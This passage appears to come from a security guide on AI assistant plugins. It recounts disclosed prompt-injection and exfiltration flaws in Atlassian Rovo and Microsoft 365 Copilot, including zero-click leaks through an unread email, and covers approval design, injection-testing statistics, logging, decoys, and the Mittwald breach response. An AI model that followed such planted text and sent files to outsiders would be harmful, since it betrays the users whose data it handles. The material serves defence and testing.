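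Varonis found the other flaw, which it called RovoBlast. One click on a prepared link was enough to start a leak, and researchers used the flaw to obtain a private key stored in Confluence. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, says the data left through Rovo's own research agent, which can browse any website. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July. Neither firm reported evidence that anyone had used these methods against a real organisation.

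Administrators can reduce the remaining risk by limiting which apps and groups use Rovo. However, if a site runs several Jira products, blocking Rovo in one leaves Rovo's search and chat available through the others. Varonis also recommends disconnecting unused services, disabling browsing agents that teams don't need, and preventing the assistant from accessing legal, personnel and financial documents.

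Microsoft 365 Copilot had two rounds of vulnerability disclosures in the same year. In June, Varonis described SearchLeak, in which one click on a Microsoft link could expose a user's emails, calendar and files. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the attack used a flaw in Microsoft's Bing that made it send a request for the attacker. Microsoft fixed the problem. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* notes that Microsoft rated it 6.5 out of 10 and the US vulnerability database 7.5, while Varonis called it critical. Microsoft gave it a lower score because the user had to click, so a company can learn little from a severity score alone about what it could have lost.

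On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to take data from Copilot, found by the security company Cato Networks. The attacker only had to send an email. The victim didn't have to open it, because Copilot could retrieve it while answering an ordinary question. Each method sent the data out by a different route. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates of the fixes.

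| Exit | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access | 17 September |
| A link in a document that Copilot created, which Microsoft's own systems later opened | 11 November |
| An image address that Bing fetched | 15 November |

ReLeak has been reported only as a demonstration by researchers. Cato says it knows of no exploitation, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports the same. But Cato can't see what happened to every Copilot customer, so an attack could have gone unnoticed.

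Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to close the code exit and roughly 12 to 16 weeks to close the other two. Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they also couldn't patch the flaws themselves in the meantime. A company that couldn't accept the risk would have had to restrict Copilot's access to mail or files.

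In two of the three cases, Bing or a background process contacted the attacker's server later, instead of Copilot doing so itself. An allowlist on the assistant's own connections would have missed those requests. For the same reason, a new feature deserves a review even when its description doesn't mention the network. The ability to create a document became a way for data to leave once another system opened the links inside it.

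### When a person has to approve the transfer

Fixed rules can't cover every transfer, because the engineer may have a good reason to send the supplier part of the specification. Willison recommends that a plugin get a person's confirmation before posting anything where an attacker could read it.

The confirmation is useful only if the person can see what is about to be sent. In Invariant Labs' test, Cursor's approval prompt didn't show the private keys in the call. An approval window should show the complete content and the actual recipient, including the account if several people use the same service. It should also reveal invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that these can hide stolen data, so that even a careful reader would approve the message.

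Labels can make the decision easier. The window could show the engineer that an email to the supplier contains one measurement, 114.3 mm, from the supplier's own data sheet. If it also listed the contract as a source, the engineer would have a reason to stop, even if the email's wording looked harmless. If the client keeps no record of sources, the engineer has to guess where each sentence came from.

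Actions that seem safe, such as sending email within the organisation, may still need approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that an approval rule with an exception for such email would prevent data theft, though not other harm. A later case suggests that this is too optimistic. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, images in it could send data to an outside server, including links for downloading the user's files. The exception would have been safe only if the mail program hadn't loaded outside images.

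People may also approve requests out of habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, but they don't measure how often. The 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite doesn't measure this either. If one request in 1,000 were hostile, somebody who approved everything without reading would be right 99.9% of the time. The share of hostile requests that people approve would be a better measure, and a company can find it by adding harmless test requests that staff ought to refuse.

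The number of approval requests probably matters as much as their design. An engineer who does five tasks a day with four tool calls each would see 20 approval windows a day, or about 4,800 in a working year of 240 days. Some vendors are moving towards asking less often. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode", in which Claude Code decides on many actions without asking, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This spares users many routine questions, but it replaces their judgement with another automated one, which can be wrong.

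For document search, a company can reduce the number of approval requests by letting fixed rules settle the clear cases. The converter accepts only a number, so its calls need no approval. The client can refuse to send the contract to any outside address and give the engineer no way to override the refusal. The engineer would then be asked only about uncertain cases, such as sending a page of the specification to the supplier. But the engineer may not be the right person to decide. Permission to read the specification doesn't include permission to share it, so the request should go to whoever is responsible for the document.

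## Testing the setup, spotting a leak and responding to one

A rule that keeps the contract inside the company is useful only if the client enforces it. One attempt to break the rule can usually show whether it does, because ordinary software with the same settings treats the same request the same way. The model may follow hostile text on one attempt and not on another, so testing it gives a rate. The company needs both results and shouldn't average them into one score, because 50 correct refusals don't protect a folder that was left open.

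### Permission tests

In a permission test, the tester writes a forbidden tool call by hand and gives it to the client as if the model had produced it. This simulates a model that obeys an attacker completely.

A forbidden request can fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a deleted test file or a network outage. Each forbidden request therefore needs a permitted one that differs from it in only one respect.

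| Limit | Should succeed | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | Open a test file in the project folder | Open a copy of the file outside the folder |
| Token | Search with a token issued for the search plugin | Search with a mail token, an expired token or no token |
| Recipient | Mail a dummy contract to a colleague who may read it | Mail it to the supplier |
| Converter's input | Send a number and a unit | Send a paragraph of text |

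Testers can easily forget to try a request with no token. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) reports that the first MCP flaw was added on 2 September 2026. The flaw was in LiteLLM, whose MCP endpoint had a fallback that substituted an empty login record, so a check that should have refused a request let it through. Tests using only valid and expired tokens might have missed this. The tester should also disconnect the login service in a test copy of the system and confirm that the plugin refuses everybody.

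The company should automate these tests and run them after every change to the client, a plugin or the document store, because any change can invalidate an earlier pass. That includes security updates. According to KIberblick, updating alone didn't fix three of October's five flaws in MCP's TypeScript kit.

### How much a clean model test proves

To test the model, the tester connects a harmless stand-in for a hostile plugin to a copy of the company's system. The document store contains dummy files with unique marker strings, and the tester counts how often a marker reaches an address that the company controls. The tester counts calls that the client blocked separately, because they show that the attack worked on the model even though nothing leaked.

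If each independent trial has a chance p of a leak, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A hundred clean trials therefore allow a true rate of about 3%. Conversely, if the true rate is 1%, the chance of at least one leak in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

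The engineer who gives the assistant five tasks a day gives it about 1,200 a year. The table assumes that a hostile plugin is connected during every task and that the true rate is the highest one consistent with the test results.

| Trials without a leak | Highest rate still allowed | Chance of at least one leak in 1,200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Over 99.9% |
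| 3,000 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 11% |

Few companies will run 30,000 trials, so a test that finds no leaks can't replace limits on files and recipients. Small tests are also poor at comparing defences. If a new filter reduces leaks from three in 100 trials to one in 100, the 95% confidence intervals for the leak rate are roughly 0.6% to 8.5% before and 0.03% to 5.4% after. These overlap so much that the improvement could be due to chance.

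Repeating the same attack text makes the result look more certain than it is, and adds less information than testing a new one. A tester who runs ten texts ten times each has 100 trials but only ten texts. If each text either always works or never does, and all ten fail, up to about 26% of similar texts could still work.

These figures are even less dependable against an adaptive attacker, because the formulas hold only if p stays the same. An attacker who revises the text after each failure may go from almost no chance of success to near certainty in one revision. The 3% limit covers only attacks like those in the test. The 95% figure for 300 attempts is no more dependable, since sending the same ineffective text 300 times would achieve nothing, while a skilled attacker might need only 20 attempts.

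The company should give a tester time to adapt their attacks. A finding such as "no leak after 40 hours of work by someone who could see every result" gives some idea of how much effort an attack would take, though it isn't a probability. Whoever tunes the defences shouldn't see all the attack texts beforehand.

### What to log

After a suspected leak, an investigator has to find out what the assistant did and whose text may have prompted it. A useful log contains the following.

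| Entry | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| User and conversation | Whose authority the assistant used |
| Plugin, version and hash of its tool text | Whether the plugin had changed since the company approved it |
| Tool call and arguments | What the model requested |
| Permanent identifier of each file | Which documents entered the conversation |
| Recipient, including the account | Who could have received the data |
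| Source of the text that preceded the call | Who may have prompted it |
| The client's decision and any approval | Whether the limits worked |

The source of the preceding text is the entry an ordinary access log is most likely to lack. If the converter turned hostile during the pipe check and the client blocked the leak, the log might look like this.

| Time | Event | Author of the new text |
|---|---|---|
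| 10:02:05 | The engineer asks for the supplier's diameters in millimetres | Engineer |
| 10:02:09 | The search plugin returns the data sheet | Supplier |
| 10:02:12 | The converter returns a figure and 900 other characters | Converter's vendor |
| 10:02:15 | The model requests the supplier's contract | Model |
| 10:02:18 | The client refuses to send 20,000 characters to the converter | Client |

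The engineer wrote nothing after the original question, which didn't mention the contract. The 900 extra characters are the most likely source of the request for it, but the data sheet and all the tool descriptions were also in the model's input. The investigator can replay the conversation in a sandbox, leaving out a different text each time, to see which omission makes the request for the contract disappear.

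The client's log can't show what a plugin does with its own code, so the company also needs the document store's log. If the client requested 10 files through the search plugin but the store's log shows 400 opened with the plugin's credential, the other 390 need an explanation. Routine indexing may account for them, which is a good reason to give indexing a separate credential.

Attackers can also target logs. Cyberdine Systems' *DomainFactory-Angriff* describes an intrusion at the German web host DomainFactory on or around 29 October 2026. The attacker obtained log files containing passwords that DomainFactory said it had logged by mistake. An assistant's log could expose even more if it held the full text of every file the model read. The client should remove credentials before it writes an entry and keep document text in a separate store that few people can open. Neither the assistant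 nor its plugins should be able to change or delete the log.

Law enforcement told DomainFactory about the intrusion on 13 November, about 15 days after it happened. A company that deleted its logs after a week would already have lost the record of how such an attack began. Keeping the main log for several months is safer, and the separate store of document text can be kept for less time.

### Decoy files and unusual access

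A decoy file has no business use, so a person who opens one directly is either lost or looking for something to take. But the search plugin also opens every file when it builds its index, and an honest question about contracts may bring up a decoy contract, so an alert on every opening would be useless. A better rule is to alert when text from a decoy enters a conversation, and to make the alert urgent if the decoy's marker string appears in an outgoing call. Even the urgent alert can miss a leak, because a model that summarises the decoy may leave out the marker.

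Decoys are best at catching bulk theft. Suppose the company puts 40 of them among the 8,000 files that the engineer may open.

| Files an attacker takes at random | Chance of taking at least one decoy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 200 | 64% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% |

An attacker who wants only the contract would probably touch no decoys at all.

An alert is also less useful the more often it is wrong. If 100 employees each give the assistant five tasks a day, it handles 120,000 tasks in a working year. An alert that fires wrongly on 0.5% of them produces 600 false alarms. With one real attack that year, at most one alert in 601 would be genuine, and staff would probably have stopped reading them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, at most one in 13 would be genuine. CrowdStrike found only two of 14 malware behaviours distinctive enough for customer alerts, which suggests that low rates are hard to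 achieve on developers' machines. A company can measure its own rate by running a new alert silently for a month.

Security firms use whole decoy servers to study attackers. GreyNoise's decoys in 2025 included a simulated developer system with a deliberately exposed key. *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) quotes the firm's finding that no attack specific to MCP appeared. The commentary also calls it strange that the decoys recorded no internet-wide scanning by security companies, which would have been an innocent reason to contact them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports sustained attacks on its own decoys, including attempts to run code through publicly reachable MCP plugins. Because the two firms set up different decoys, comparing their results doesn't show how much attacks have increased. The results also don't give a false-alarm rate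 for decoy files inside a company, where employees have legitimate reasons to search.

Alerts for unusual access can cover files that aren't decoys. If the pipe check normally needs 10 files, an attempt to open 100 is worth investigating. But attackers can open too few files to trigger an alert, or make their activity look ordinary, as one did at Mittwald.

### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald's MCP plugin connected to mStudio, the company's control panel, and let customers manage their websites through an AI assistant. Managing director Robert Meyer published a timeline on 7 November 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, added the events of the following week.

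| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tested a flaw in the plugin |
| From 23 October | The attacker opened test accounts and behaved much like a normal customer |
| 27 October | The attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour, blocked the attacker's first account and switched off the plugin |
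| 5 November | Mittwald blocked projects with traces of the attack and disabled mStudio logins and SSH, a method of remote access |
| 6 November | Mittwald finished examining 56 compromised projects and found no others |
| 7 November | Mittwald restored mStudio and SSH |
| 12 November | Attackers exploited a flaw in Mittwald's company website, and Mittwald shut down customer access again |
| 13 November | Mittwald restored customer access but kept the plugin offline |

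The attacker stole session tokens, which keep a customer logged in. David explains that someone with a stolen token needs neither the password nor the second login factor, because the service checked both before issuing the token. Each token gave access to every project its owner could open. Mittwald said the attacker had read no passwords.

None of these accounts describes a model that followed hostile instructions, so the breach is evidence about flawed plugins and stolen credentials, not about how well models resist prompt injection. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, because only seconds passed between some steps. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that the company offered no other evidence. Ordinary scripts are also fast, and speed would be an even weaker clue in a company whose own assistants make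 several tool calls a minute.

It was also unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's code or in an MCP library, which matters to anyone else using that library. Mittwald promised a detailed account for the week of 9 November, but it had not appeared when Cornelißen wrote on 13 November. Mittwald said that nobody had taken over or defaced its website in the second attack, and that it had found no sign that anyone had accessed internal systems. Customers' websites and mailboxes kept running.

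### What to do first after a leak

The company should first disconnect the suspect plugin for all users, and stop its process if it runs locally, because every further conversation may expose more files. If the alarm is false, employees may lose a useful tool for a day, but that does little harm compared with a continuing leak.

Disconnecting the plugin doesn't disable tokens that an attacker has already copied, so the company should revoke them next. Mittwald switched off its plugin on 4 November, but customer logins and SSH stayed open until about 11:34 the next morning, according to CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team. Mittwald eventually revoked every token and blocked API keys, the credentials that programs use, as a precaution. Cornelißen's timeline gives no date for the revocation, so it is unclear whether the stolen tokens still worked overnight.

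If the company can't tell which tokens an attacker copied, it should revoke them all. *Einbruch bei GitBook* (Dobler, 2026) reports that GitBook did this after a break-in. Programs that rely on the old tokens stop working until somebody replaces them. A password change may leave existing sessions open, and some services accept a revoked token until it expires, so the company should try a revoked token and confirm that the service refuses it.

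The company should then copy the logs of the client, the plugin, the document store and the login service before reinstalling anything, along with the plugin's code and the tool text it was giving the model. If a vendor hosts the plugin, the company should ask the vendor for its logs immediately, in case the vendor deletes them on a schedule.

Once the evidence is safe, the investigator can work out which files were exposed, usually many more than are known to have leaked. If the search plugin was hostile, all 8,000 files that its credential opened were exposed, even if the client's log shows only 10 requests. If the remote converter was hostile, the log of what the client sent it is a better guide to which files were exposed. The period of exposure starts when the plugin could first have caused harm, which may be long before anyone noticed. Mittwald treats all data from 27 October onwards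 as compromised.

An investigator also has to count whatever each exposed credential opens, because one credential may lead to another. The blockchain infrastructure company Chainstack had an MCP plugin in its development environment that required no login and had full administrator rights. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* reports that compromised machine credentials later opened parts of the live system, and that a network key allowed a connection to the database network. The attacker queried a live database of customer details. A count of only the files in the development environment would have missed that loss, which was the most important one.

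The company can now replace the secrets that were in those files. Replacing them while the hostile plugin was still connected could have exposed the new ones too. Mittwald told affected customers to replace stored credentials for databases, mail accounts and outside services. It also told them to look for keys and SSH users they hadn't created, since an attacker who has added an account can get back in after the stolen tokens stop working.

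Replacing a password can break whatever still uses the old one. DomainFactory gave its resellers until 22:00 on 20 November to change their passwords and said it would reset the rest itself. Cyberdine Systems warned that a website would then show an error until someone entered the new database password. A company that already has a list of its credentials and where it uses each one can avoid much of this disruption.

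People whose data was exposed need to know what data an attacker could have reached, what the company has confirmed and what they should do. Mittwald emailed affected customers and gave web agencies text to send to their own clients. Notification comes last here because it depends on the earlier findings, but the company may have to give notice before the investigation is complete. Under EU data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company can add details later. Mittwald informed the authorities on 5 November, a day after it discovered the attack.

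Before the company reconnects the plugin, it should fix the cause and repeat the permission tests. Mittwald restored its control panel within days but left the plugin offline and pointed customers to its command-line tool instead.

### A checklist for judging a deployment

The reviewer should see the test result for each item below, because a written policy or a vendor's assurance isn't enough to pass it. The limits on credentials and recipients deserve the most weight, because they still work when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

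| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the company know which plugins it runs? | A list with a named owner for each, which matches the plugins connected to the client |
| Does it notice when a plugin changes? | The client blocks a test plugin after someone changes one word of its description |
| Do credentials open only what the work requires? | A count of the files that each credential opens when someone logs in with it |
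| Do plugins reject the wrong tokens? | Logged refusals of an expired token, a missing token and one meant for another service |
| Are local plugins confined? | A test program in the plugin's sandbox can't open a file or web address outside its limits |
| Are the assistant's settings out of its reach? | A handwritten tool call to add a plugin fails |
| Does the client control where data goes? | It stops a dummy contract addressed to a forbidden recipient, and to an outsider's account at a permitted service |
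| Can people see what they approve? | An approval window that shows the full content and actual recipient of a test message |
| How often does the model obey hostile text? | The numbers of trials, distinct texts and leaks, the model version, and whether the tester could adapt |
| Could the company reconstruct a leak? | Someone who didn't run the test identifies the file, recipient and source of the text from the logs alone |
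| Does anyone respond to alerts? | The time from a decoy alert to a person's response, and the number of false alarms last month |
| Can the company cut off a plugin quickly? | The time in a drill from the decision to the first refusal of a revoked token |
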